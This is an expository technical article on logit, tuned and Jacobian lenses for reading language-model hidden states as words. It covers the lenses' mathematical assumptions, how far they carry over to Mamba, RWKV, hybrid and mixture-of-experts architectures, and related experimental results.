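# Lens-style decoding of state-space, hybrid and mixture-of-experts language models

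## How hidden states are read as words

A language model takes in and produces text, but in between it works with vectors, which are long lists of unlabeled numbers. A lens turns one of these intermediate vectors into words by applying the step that the model normally uses at the end to score possible next words. This gives a ranked list of vocabulary entries. Researchers use lenses to see roughly how deep in the model an answer appears and whether anything else appears before it.

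Lenses were developed on dense transformers, and many newer models keep only part of that design. A lens still produces words for these models because they end in the same kind of scoring step. It is less clear what those words are evidence of, since that depends on the assumptions behind the lens and on where else the model stores information.

### Tokens, blocks and the residual stream

Text reaches a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 to 250,000 entries. The model turns each token into a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and a stack of layers (also called blocks) then works on these vectors. For each token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. A block does not replace that vector. It adds to it:

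$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream as it enters block $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is whatever the block computes. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe the stream at the first layer as encoding little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, a single fixed matrix is enough to extract the next-token prediction from it.

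In most current models, which are "pre-norm", each block rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size, computes on that copy, and adds the result to the original stream. The rescaling step is either LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, or the simpler RMSNorm, which only divides by the root-mean-square size. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Because the blocks add to the unscaled stream, the last hidden state is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the blocks.

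The final normaliser rescales the last hidden state, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token, turns it into one score (a logit) per token. Softmax then converts these scores into probabilities.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Because the stream is a sum, the model's output can be written in terms of the stream at any depth, with $L$ standing for the last block:

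$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L} F_k(h_k)\Big)\Big)$$

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, simply deletes the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This amounts to assuming that the remaining blocks add nothing and computing what the model would then output. On GPT-2 this gave surprisingly sensible results, with guesses that moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer. One reason to expect some success is that a network that only adds to a vector can easily use the same coordinates throughout, though it doesn't have to. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows. Only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. The next section discusses the assumption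 of shared coordinates and several others.

The logit lens did worse on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, showed that it gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top word was often the input token. Even readouts that looked reasonable favoured some vocabulary entries far more than the final output does. This skew was 4 or 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo. By the same measure, the final outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits.

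Belrose and colleagues had two diagnoses. Deleting the sum treats the later blocks as if they contributed zero on average, and a trained network may well rely on their average contribution. And the coordinates really do drift: the statistics of the hidden states change with depth, sometimes abruptly, when a few coordinates with enormous variance appear. Their tuned lens has one learned correction for each problem:

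$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The constant vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the missing average contribution, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates layer $\ell$'s coordinates into those of the final layer. To fit them, one freezes the model, runs it over ordinary text, and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match.) Belrose and colleagues chose the model's own output as the target, rather than the true next word, so that fitting would not reward the correction for adding information about language that the model lacks. By their standard, agreement with the final output, the tuned lens was a clear improvement, with far less skew.

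### The Jacobian lens

That standard turned out to be a problem, because a map trained to reproduce the model's final answer will do so as early as it can, even at depths where the model is still computing something else. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show this with a question whose answer is "red", which the model reaches through the intermediate step of identifying the planet Mars. With depth rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens shows Mars and then red in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah". They also found that in roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes from $b_\ell$, a constant that does not depend on the input.

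Their replacement, published in July 2026, is the Jacobian lens or J-lens, and it is where current work on lenses mostly starts. It drops training against the output and measures cause and effect inside the model. Take the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and nudge it slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden state at that position and, by way of attention, at later positions $t'$ too. For small nudges the relation is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The lens averages this matrix:

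$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\;t,\;t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The average runs over positions and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. The Jacobian for one prompt reflects both a vector's general tendency to produce some word and how that particular prompt uses the vector. Averaging is meant to keep the general tendency and remove the prompt-specific effects, to show which words an activation promotes across contexts, as *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) puts it. Including later positions also matters, because a concept may be in use now but reach the output only several tokens later.

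Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. So all three methods apply a linear map (plus a constant, for the tuned lens) and then the model's own last two steps. They differ in where the map comes from.

Details of the method vary. Gurnee and colleagues' default for Sonnet 4.5 differentiates the second-to-last layer's output, skipping the last block, which seemed to add noise. Their pseudocode sums over the later positions, whereas the formula averages over them. If prompts have equal length and every pair of positions counts equally, this changes $J_\ell$ only by a constant factor, which the final normaliser removes.

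Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) point out in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* that a token's rank depends only on the inner product of $h_\ell$ with one fixed direction, $J_\ell^\top \Gamma u_w$, where $u_w$ is the token's row of $W_U$ and $\Gamma$ holds the normaliser's learned gains. This is because RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the same positive number, which cannot change the order of the scores. Each vocabulary token has its own direction at each layer, and researchers can measure a hidden state along that direction, add the direction to the state, or remove it.

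Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and they checked how high each lens ranked that concept at any layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and word associations, and large on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. At predicting the model's own next token, however, the tuned lens is best by construction, and the J-lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues count this in the J-lens's favour, which is fair if the goal is to see intermediate steps, though they both invented the J-lens and chose the test.

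The lens's readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, so the absence of a concept there means little. The lens also shows only single tokens, so when a model is using the concept "black hole", an example from Gong and colleagues, it can at best show "black".

### Four kinds of model

Each layer of a dense transformer has an attention module, which moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately. Every token goes through all of the layer's weights, and attention looks up earlier tokens in the KV cache, a store of keys and values that grows with the text. Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B are open models of this kind, and Gong and colleagues still used all three as test models in August 2026.

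Each layer of a state-space model (SSM) has a recurrent state of fixed size instead of attention. The layer updates this state at every token and computes its output from it, so anything it retains from a long text must fit in the state. The model still has a residual stream, but researchers can also look for information in the recurrent state. Mamba is the best-known open line of SSMs. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) examines several models, including the latest version, Mamba-3. The Mamba models in the study have 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

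A hybrid model combines full-attention layers with SSM or linear-attention layers, both of which keep a fixed-size recurrent state. It therefore stores information about earlier text in both a growing KV cache and these recurrent states. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning is a current example, with Mamba-2 and attention layers among its 52 blocks.

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts. A small router sends each token to a few of them, so most of the model's parameters are unused for any given token. Thinking Machines' Inkling has about 950 billion parameters in 66 layers, each with 256 routed experts and 2 shared ones, according to the notes to *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a J-lens fitted to that model and stored on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. In the notes, "hybrid" attention refers to a mix of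 short-window and full attention, not a mix of attention and recurrence.

The kinds overlap. Nemotron 3.5 is a hybrid with MoE layers, and uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

### Recalling a fact and finding one in the prompt

A model completing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" can produce "Paris" only if training has stored that fact in its weights. This is called factual recall. If a prompt states that Anna's locker code is 4312 and later asks for the code, the model has to get the number from the earlier text because its weights don't contain it. This is called in-context retrieval. A lens may show the answer rising up the rankings in much the same way for both.

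Recall and retrieval put different demands on the architecture. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in transformers, feed-forward networks play a large part in supplying stored facts, while attention routes information between positions. Replacing attention with a fixed-size state should therefore hurt retrieval more than recall, and replacing feed-forward networks with experts should mainly affect recall. The division is only approximate, because recall also requires carrying information forward. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, for example, the name comes several tokens before the model has to produce the city.

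### What a model holds and what it uses

Decoding a word from a vector does not establish that the model uses that information. Barez and colleagues argue that a token decoded with the logit lens or the tuned lens is at most information recoverable from the activation. The J-lens gives somewhat better evidence of use because it is defined by derivatives of the model's own computation. But those derivatives are averaged over other prompts and hold only for small changes, so its readout for any one prompt is still a hypothesis.

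Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the J-lens work, compares the worry that a readout may only track the model's computation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The researchers tested this by editing the hidden states. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and the J-lens shows "spider" partway through, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer became 6. In a larger test, Claude had to think of an item from a category and then name it, and swapping J-lens directions put the substitute among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. A lens that gives good readouts does not necessarily give good edits, and Wang and Reid test both, treating them as related but separate empirical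 questions.

Activation patching, the most common causal test, does not need a lens. It replaces an internal vector with its value from another run and measures the change in output. One might run a model on the Eiffel Tower prompt, save the residual stream at some layer and position, then run the model on "The Colosseum is in the city of" and insert the saved vector at the same place. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the vector carried information that the later layers use. The experimenter has to choose the layer and position, and repeating the test across many of them shows where the information matters. The patched vector comes from a real run, whereas the spider edit used directions computed from the lens. Patching can miss information that the model also keeps somewhere else, and a place with a strong effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

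A model can also use information that a lens does not show. When Anthropic's researchers removed the most active J-lens content at every position, Claude's multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, but it still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before. They also list recalling simple facts among the tasks that mostly do not involve this content. This makes factual recall harder to study with a lens. The answer will appear in the last few layers regardless, because all three lenses converge on the next token there, but the step that retrieved it may never appear in the readout.

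## What vocabulary projection assumes about the residual stream

The logit lens formula does not mention attention. Applied from the first block to the last, the update rule gives:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + \dots + F_L(h_L)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's embedding, the vector it starts with. The only fact the derivation uses about each $F_k$ is that the model adds its output to the stream. $F_k$ can be an attention module, a Mamba layer or a set of experts, and it can depend on earlier tokens or on a memory that the layer keeps elsewhere. Stopping the sum just before block $\ell$ gives $h_\ell$, the vector that the logit lens decodes. The same method can therefore be applied to any pre-norm residual network, but the formula alone doesn't determine whether the decoded words are informative.

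### A worked example

Take an invented model whose vectors have two numbers and whose vocabulary has two words. The row of $W_U$ for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "Rome" is (0, 1), so the first number in the stream is the score for Paris and the second is the score for Rome. At some position the stream starts at (0.2, 0.6), and two layers then add (0.9, 0.1) and (1.4, −0.3). With an RMSNorm whose gains are all 1, the logit lens gives:

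| Point in the model | Stream | Paris | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.2, 0.6) | 29% | 71% |
| After adding (0.9, 0.1) | (1.1, 0.7) | 61% | 39% |
| After adding (1.4, −0.3) | (2.5, 0.4) | 76% | 24% |

The first update changes the top word from Rome to Paris. Before normalisation, Paris's final score is 2.1 higher than Rome's, which is exactly the sum of −0.4 from the starting vector, +0.8 from the first update and +1.7 from the second.

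The first update might come from an attention layer that copied something from earlier in the prompt, an SSM layer that read its recurrent state, or two experts whose outputs the model added together. The numbers in the table would be the same in each case, so we can't tell from them which of these produced the update.

### Five assumptions

Reading the table as an account of how the model reached "Paris" takes more than arithmetic. Later sections refer to these assumptions by number.

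1. Updates are additive. Each block adds to the stream, and nothing rescales or mixes what earlier blocks wrote there.
2. Intermediate and final layers share a basis. If a direction stands for Paris at the end, it stands for Paris earlier too.
3. The final normaliser suits early states, although training fitted its gains to the last hidden state only.
4. What matters at a position is in that position's stream.
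5. A layer's write, meaning the vector it adds, splits into meaningful parts, such as the contributions of single attention heads or single experts.

The logit lens relies on the first four assumptions. Splitting a write matters only when researchers project one layer's output, or part of it, instead of the whole stream. The J-lens does not need a shared basis, because $J_\ell$ maps a state into the final layer's coordinates before normalisation. It doesn't strictly need additive updates either, since any differentiable network has a Jacobian. But it takes the stream at one position as input, so it depends on Assumption 4 as much as the logit lens does.

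### Where dense transformers already break them

The original transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalised after each addition, so that $h_{\ell+1} = \text{norm}(h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell))$. Each layer then rescales everything written before it by an amount that depends on the whole vector, so the final state is no longer a plain sum (Assumption 1). *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) adapts the lens to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine built on a post-norm transformer. It sets the outputs of the later blocks to zero but keeps the normalisers that follow those blocks, without their constant offsets. The chess rating of moves chosen from these readouts rose with depth, from 351 at the input to 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 for the full network. This is good evidence that the adapted lens shows something real, though it is a different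 operation from the logit lens.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash departs from the plain sum in another way. Its hyper-connections keep several parallel copies of the stream and mix them with learned coefficients, so the derivation of the logit lens doesn't apply to this model. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses on Hugging Face, includes a J-lens for it.

Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 are smaller departures. They normalise a block's output before adding it to the stream, as *Peri-LN* (2025) describes. The stream is still a sum, but splitting a write into parts (Assumption 5) now has to account for the extra normaliser. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in OLMo models, adding up the attention heads' separate contributions while ignoring this normaliser gives 3.05 times the correct total. Multiplying each head's contribution by the scaling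 that the normaliser applied at that token brings the ratio to 0.9999. The correction is exact because, once the size of the full output is known, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by a fixed number. Llama-3.1, which uses ordinary pre-norm, gives 1.0008 with no correction.

This determines how the pieces add up, but it doesn't show that each piece means anything on its own. A network can also be split in more than one way. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) extends the logit lens with higher-order terms, and its fullest expansion splits a network of $L$ blocks into $2^L$ paths from input to output.

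The shared basis (Assumption 2) fails more often than additivity does, and additivity does not guarantee it. In the invented model, a block could respond to the stream (0.2, 0.6) by adding (0.4, −0.4), which gives (0.6, 0.2). This update is additive, but it swaps the two coordinates. If the block swaps the coordinates of every state, the earlier layer stores Paris in the coordinate that the final layer uses for Rome, and a logit lens at the earlier layer gives the wrong city every time.

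Real drift is more gradual. Belrose and colleagues took tuned-lens corrections trained at one layer of Pythia 12B and applied them at others. The corrections worked nearly as well at nearby layers, but performance dropped more as the statistics of the hidden states diverged (a rank correlation of −0.78 between the drop in performance and similarity). Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominate those statistics, and the drift is smooth when they are removed. Drift may also matter little for an answer the model is already close to outputting. On Gemma-3-4B-it, *MicroLens* (2026) found that the J-lens, which corrects for drift, shows such answers only a layer or two before the logit lens does.

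In a related failure, which Belrose and colleagues saw in BLOOM and OPT, the readout repeats the input token. This should be most common in models that use a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding, as the original Mamba models do.

The bias towards some tokens comes from the deleted terms. Suppose that, averaged over all prompts, the two later layers of the invented model add (1, 0). A logit lens at the start then underrates Paris by the same amount on every prompt. Belrose and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated estimate should not move in a predictable direction as evidence comes in, but the readouts of a biased lens do. So a word that climbs steadily through the layers may be one that the later layers promote on every prompt.

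The final normaliser divides the state by its overall size, which doesn't change the ranking of words, although one enormous coordinate will inflate that size and flatten the probabilities. The learned gains do change the ranking, which is the problem for Assumption 3. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports final-normaliser weights in Gemma-2 from about −1.10 to 81.50. Gemma adds 1 to each weight before multiplying, so the actual gains run from about −0.10 to 82.50. Leaving these gains out of a lens is wrong, but including them scales an early state by factors learned for the final one. In the invented model, a gain of 3 on the second coordinate makes the middle state (1.1, 0.7) decode to Rome again, while the final state still decodes to Paris.

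Even a dense transformer does not keep everything relevant in one position's stream (Assumption 4), since attention retrieves information from other positions. But the keys and values come from the streams at those positions, so a researcher can apply the lens there instead. A recurrent state has no corresponding position where the lens could be applied. When Wang and Reid fit the J-lens on Mamba models, the derivatives pass through the recurrent state to later tokens. But the fitted lens multiplies only the stream vector, so the readout omits whatever the recurrent state already holds.

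### Which measurements survive a change of scale

Apart from the failures above in what a lens shows, some numbers computed from a lens may not be meaningful, because they depend on arbitrary features of how a network represents its residual stream. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) gives the clearest version of this argument.

Pick any positive number $a_\ell$ for each depth, and build a second network whose stream is $\tilde h_\ell = a_\ell h_\ell$. Each block reads the stream through a normaliser, which ignores overall size, so $F_\ell(a_\ell h_\ell) = F_\ell(h_\ell)$. The second network multiplies each block's write by $a_\ell$, and then multiplies the whole sum, old stream included, by $a_{\ell+1}/a_\ell$:

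$$\tilde h_{\ell+1} = \frac{a_{\ell+1}}{a_\ell}\big[a_\ell h_\ell + a_\ell F_\ell(h_\ell)\big] = a_{\ell+1}h_{\ell+1}$$

The final normaliser removes the last factor, so the two networks give the same output on every prompt. Their average Jacobians differ, however:

$$\tilde J_\ell = \frac{a_{\text{final}}}{a_\ell}\,J_\ell$$

The J-lens readout does not change, because $\tilde J_\ell \tilde h_\ell = a_{\text{final}} J_\ell h_\ell$ and the normaliser removes the factor $a_{\text{final}}$ too. But the norm of $J_\ell$, its trace, or any other measure of its size can be set to any value at a given depth without changing the model's behaviour. A claim such as "layer 30 has twice as much influence as layer 40, because its Jacobian is twice as large" is therefore unsupported.

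A tuned lens no longer fits after the rescaling, because its constant $b_\ell$ stays the same size while the stream grows. Suppose the fitted correction adds (0.5, 0) to the state (0.2, 0.6). The result is (0.7, 0.6), and the lens gives Paris. If the stream doubles and the correction stays the same, the result is (0.9, 1.2), and the lens gives Rome. The lens needs refitting even though the model's behavior is unchanged.

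Mazaheri adds two qualifications. The factors must vary with depth, because doubling the stream everywhere does not change $J_\ell$. And a standard pre-norm network cannot apply the factor $a_{\ell+1}/a_\ell$, because its skip connection passes the old stream on unchanged, so the rescaled network computes the same function with a slightly different architecture. The argument still holds, because it requires only two networks with identical behaviour and different Jacobians.

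Mazaheri also checked the identity numerically on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 onward. The largest change in any output score was 0.000014, and the target concept's percentile rank under the J-lens moved by at most 0.000004. The average diagonal entry of $J_\ell$ changed by a factor of 2.0000 at layer 19 and 1.0000 at layer 20, as the formula predicts. The check needs 32-bit arithmetic (fp32) because in the 16-bit format bf16, rounding alone causes a drift of about 3%, which would hide an exact result.

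Mazaheri tested whether each model scales as the argument requires before basing any lens result on it. One Gemma-3 checkpoint failed because its gated feed-forward network was homogeneous of degree 1.76 to 1.93, so doubling the input multiplies the output by roughly 3.4 to 3.8, rather than by 2 as degree 1 would. The checkpoint's published lens also contained values too small for the 16-bit format fp16. Mazaheri tested a Gemma-4 model separately and used it instead. The Gemma-3 failure is a reason to screen each checkpoint, but it is much weaker evidence against using lenses on Gemma-3 in general, since *MicroLens* got sensible readouts from a smaller model in the same family.

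The residual stream's coordinates can change in more than scale. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, consider any invertible change of coordinates $M$ at layer $\ell$, with the later blocks adjusted to undo it. The Jacobian becomes $J_\ell M^{-1}$ and the state becomes $M h_\ell$, so their product and the J-lens readout stay the same. The angles between the lens's word directions generally change, but Murphy and Brostow prove that when blocks read the state through RMSNorm, the weights after the normaliser can absorb $M$ only if it is a rotation or reflection times a single scale factor. LayerNorm also permits a shift, which does not affect the word directions. These changes preserve angles, so in these models the angle between the directions for "dog" and "puppy" reflects what the network computes, while the lengths of the directions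 depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The logit lens depends on the basis of the residual stream. If the stream is rotated at one depth and the next block undoes the rotation, the model behaves as before, but the logit lens gives different words at that depth. The lens therefore relies on the shared-basis assumption. A plain skip connection does not allow the stream to be rotated or rescaled at only one depth, which is probably part of why the logit lens works as often as it does.

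Murphy and Brostow compared how 23 language models from five families arrange the same 1,456 words, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same arrangement. The rows of $W_U$ alone scored 0.64 between families, and J-lens directions from late layers scored 0.78. When they replaced the trained blocks of ten models with random ones and kept the trained $W_U$, the J-lens directions still scored 0.57. These results suggest that the trained layers contribute, but that much of what the J-lens directions have in common across models is the unembedding matrix, carried back along the skip connections.

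### When an average derivative is a good readout

The J-lens can be inaccurate even though it cancels out arbitrary coordinates. It replaces all the remaining layers with one matrix, an average of many local slopes, which can approximate a curved function badly. Two mathematical papers from 2026 analyze when this approximation is accurate, and they reach different conclusions about how far the usual theorem applies.

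*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* treats the rest of the network as a function $f$ from a hidden state to the average of the final states at the current and later positions. The least-squares linear approximation to $f$ has slope $\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. The paper applies Stein's lemma, which implies that the average Jacobian of $f$ equals this slope if hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution.

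$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The proof uses integration by parts to turn the average slope of $f$ into a correlation between $f$ and the slope of the log-density of $h$. For a Gaussian, the log-density's slope is linear in $h$, so the correlation reduces to the one in least squares.

Without the Gaussian condition, the average Jacobian can differ greatly from the least-squares fit, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let $f(h) = h^3$. If $h$ is standard normal, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. If $h$ is instead close to either +1 or −1, equally often, the average slope is still about 3 but the least-squares slope is about 1, so the average Jacobian would overstate the linear relationship about threefold.

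For non-Gaussian states, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* gives the gap exactly, as the covariance between $f$ and the nonlinear part of the log-density's slope. Curvature causes a separate error that no linear map can remove. In Qwen3-8B both errors shrink towards the output, so readouts in early layers may be noisy because too much nonlinear computation remains. The R-lens, a variant in the Hugging Face collection, holds some of the nonlinear factors constant while computing derivatives, and its documentation reports cleaner readouts in early layers.

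Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer hidden states are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The objection looks largely right. If the average Jacobian were close to the least-squares map, the J-lens should behave much like a lens trained to predict the final state. But the J-lens and the tuned lens give different results, as in the Mars example, and *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) describes them as measuring different things. The comparison is imperfect, because the tuned lens has a different training target and ignores later positions. Still, the theorem is best read as describing an ideal case.

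Ostrow and colleagues ask instead which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they show that

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a small push along $v$ has on the final states. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is high when the push has the same effect at successive later tokens, and context coherence, $\rho_c$, is high when it has the same effect in different prompts. If a direction's effect reverses between tokens or between prompts, it largely cancels out of the average, even if each effect is strong. So the lens picks up information like a document's topic more readily than information like the next word's part of speech, and it can miss a concept that the model uses differently in each context.

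This formula does not take into account how much the hidden states vary along a direction from prompt to prompt. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens favours can account for almost none of the variation in the hidden states, or almost all of it. That fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-lens content never made up more than a tenth of the variance.

The experimental support comes only from toy models. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of eight positions at its own speed. The theory predicts that the lens will rank the variables from slowest to fastest, because a fast variable's effects cancel across tokens. The lens produced this ranking in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other. Their formula also omits the effect of a state on its own position,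 which the original J-lens includes, and this may matter. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, removing the same-position terms from a lens for Qwen3-8B cut the average number of layer-and-position cells that showed the right intermediate concept from 18.7 to 15.0. Keeping only the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians raised the average to 22.1.

That selection ranks pairs by the size of their Jacobians. Mazaheri's argument allows this within a layer, because rescaling changes every pair there by the same factor. The paper also reports that total Jacobian size falls with depth, but this compares different layers, and the total could rise with depth in a rescaled network that behaves identically.

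The average also depends on the text used to compute it. *Sparse Readout Prism* describes J-lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text that decode the same hidden state into different languages. Breaking the unembedding matrix into sparse features, which requires no text, gave a more consistent result, with the same feature dominating under both lenses on 77 of 80 prompts. The concept seems to be in the hidden state, while the language it is decoded into depends at least partly on the fitting corpus.

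## Logit and tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV

The logit lens can be applied to Mamba and RWKV even though they have no attention, because each layer normalises a copy of the residual stream, computes on that copy and adds the result back. Whether the decoded words are informative depends on what each layer adds and on how early the stream aligns with the unembedding matrix.

### Inside a Mamba block

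A Mamba block normalises the stream at each position $t$ and projects the result into two wider vectors:

$$n_t=\text{norm}(h_{\ell,t}),\qquad x_t=W_x n_t,\qquad z_t=W_z n_t$$

In Mamba 2.8b, the stream has 2,560 numbers per position, while $x_t$ and $z_t$ each have 5,120 numbers, called channels. The block applies most of its operations to $x_t$ and later uses $z_t$ as a gate.

A short convolution then mixes each channel $i$ with its own values at the three preceding positions:

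$$c_{t,i}=\text{SiLU}\Big(b_i+\sum_{k=0}^{3}w_{i,k}\,x_{t-k,i}\Big)$$

SiLU is the function $a/(1+\exp(-a))$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero.

The selective SSM gives the block its long memory. As Danielle and Paulo explain in an online introduction to Mamba, it keeps 16 numbers for each channel. At every token it lets part of this memory decay, writes in something from $c_t$ and reads out a result. "Selective" means that the current token determines how much the layer keeps, writes and reads. Over the whole text so far, this amounts to a weighted sum:

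$$y_t = D\odot c_t+\sum_{j\le t}M_{t,j}\odot c_j$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel, $D$ is a learned vector that scales the current token's direct contribution to the output, and $M_{t,j}$ holds one weight per channel. A weight is large if the layer wrote token $j$ strongly to its memory, little of it has decayed since, and the layer reads that part of the memory at $t$. These weights play the same role as attention weights, but they need not be positive or sum to 1.

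The gate and the output projection complete the block, which then adds its result to the stream:

$$F_{\ell,t} = W_{\text{out}}\big(y_t\odot\text{SiLU}(z_t)\big),\qquad h_{\ell+1,t}=h_{\ell,t}+F_{\ell,t}$$

In a transformer layer, attention moves information between positions and a feed-forward network processes each position, and each writes separately to the residual stream. A Mamba block does both jobs but writes only once. Its convolution and SSM move information between positions. Without them, the block would compute $W_{\text{out}}(x_t\odot\text{SiLU}(z_t))$, which is a gated feed-forward network of a kind many transformers use.

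Mamba blocks are smaller than transformer blocks, so a Mamba model of the same size has more of them. Wang and Reid list 64 blocks for Mamba-1 2.8B and 32 for the transformer Pythia-2.8B, with residual streams of the same width. A Mamba block writes to the stream once and a transformer block writes twice, so each model makes 64 writes in total, and it is reasonable to compare them at the same fraction of their depth. But a Mamba write can't be divided into attention and feed-forward contributions to find which one produced a word, as a transformer block's writes can.

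RWKV, another recurrent design, keeps the two writes:

$$a=h_\ell+\text{TimeMix}(\text{norm}(h_\ell)),\qquad h_{\ell+1}=a+\text{ChannelMix}(\text{norm}(a))$$

Time-mix is a form of linear attention. It computes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens by dividing one running sum by another, with weights that decay over time. In RWKV-v4 the decay rates are fixed after training, whereas Mamba recomputes them at every token. Channel-mix acts roughly like a feed-forward network. Decoding $a$ as well as $h_{\ell+1}$ gives a reading between time-mix and channel-mix, which is not possible in Mamba.

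### Where a lens can attach

Mamba 2.8b has several places where a researcher might try to decode a vector:

| Place | Size per position | What a lens would read there |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream between blocks | 2,560 | Everything written so far at this position |
| One block's write, $F_{\ell,t}$ | 2,560 | What this block adds |
| Gated SSM output | 5,120 | The same write, once multiplied by $W_{\text{out}}$, and divisible by channel |
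| SSM output before the gate, $y_t$ | 5,120 | What the SSM delivers, whether or not it reaches the stream |
| Recurrent state | 81,920 | The layer's memory of the text, which needs a map of its own |

The logit lens and the tuned lens normally decode the residual stream between blocks. A single write to the stream also has the right dimension for $W_U$, but normalising it on its own removes its magnitude, so a negligible write and a decisive one can give the same list of tokens. Dividing the write by the magnitude of the whole stream instead keeps the two distinguishable.

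Decoding before the gate is riskier. Suppose $y_t$ has two channels with values (3, 1), and $W_{\text{out}}$ sends the first to the score for Paris and the second to the score for Rome. A lens that skips the gate favours Paris. If the gate's values are (0.1, 2), the block writes (0.3, 2), which favours Rome.

### The first direct test

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, fitted tuned lenses to Mamba 790m, 1.4b and 2.8b and to RWKV-v4 3b. They used a slice of the Pile's validation set and followed the original transformer recipe as closely as they could. These models and the comparison Pythia transformers were all trained on the Pile, so training data should not explain much of any difference between their results.

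Paulo and colleagues scored each layer by perplexity, a measure of how well its readout predicts the next token. A perplexity of 20 means as much uncertainty, on average, as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In both Mamba and RWKV, the tuned lens's perplexity fell monotonically with depth, as it does in transformers, and was lower than the logit lens's at every layer. The results were published as curves without a table of values, so they show which lens did better and how perplexity changed with depth, but not the exact differences.

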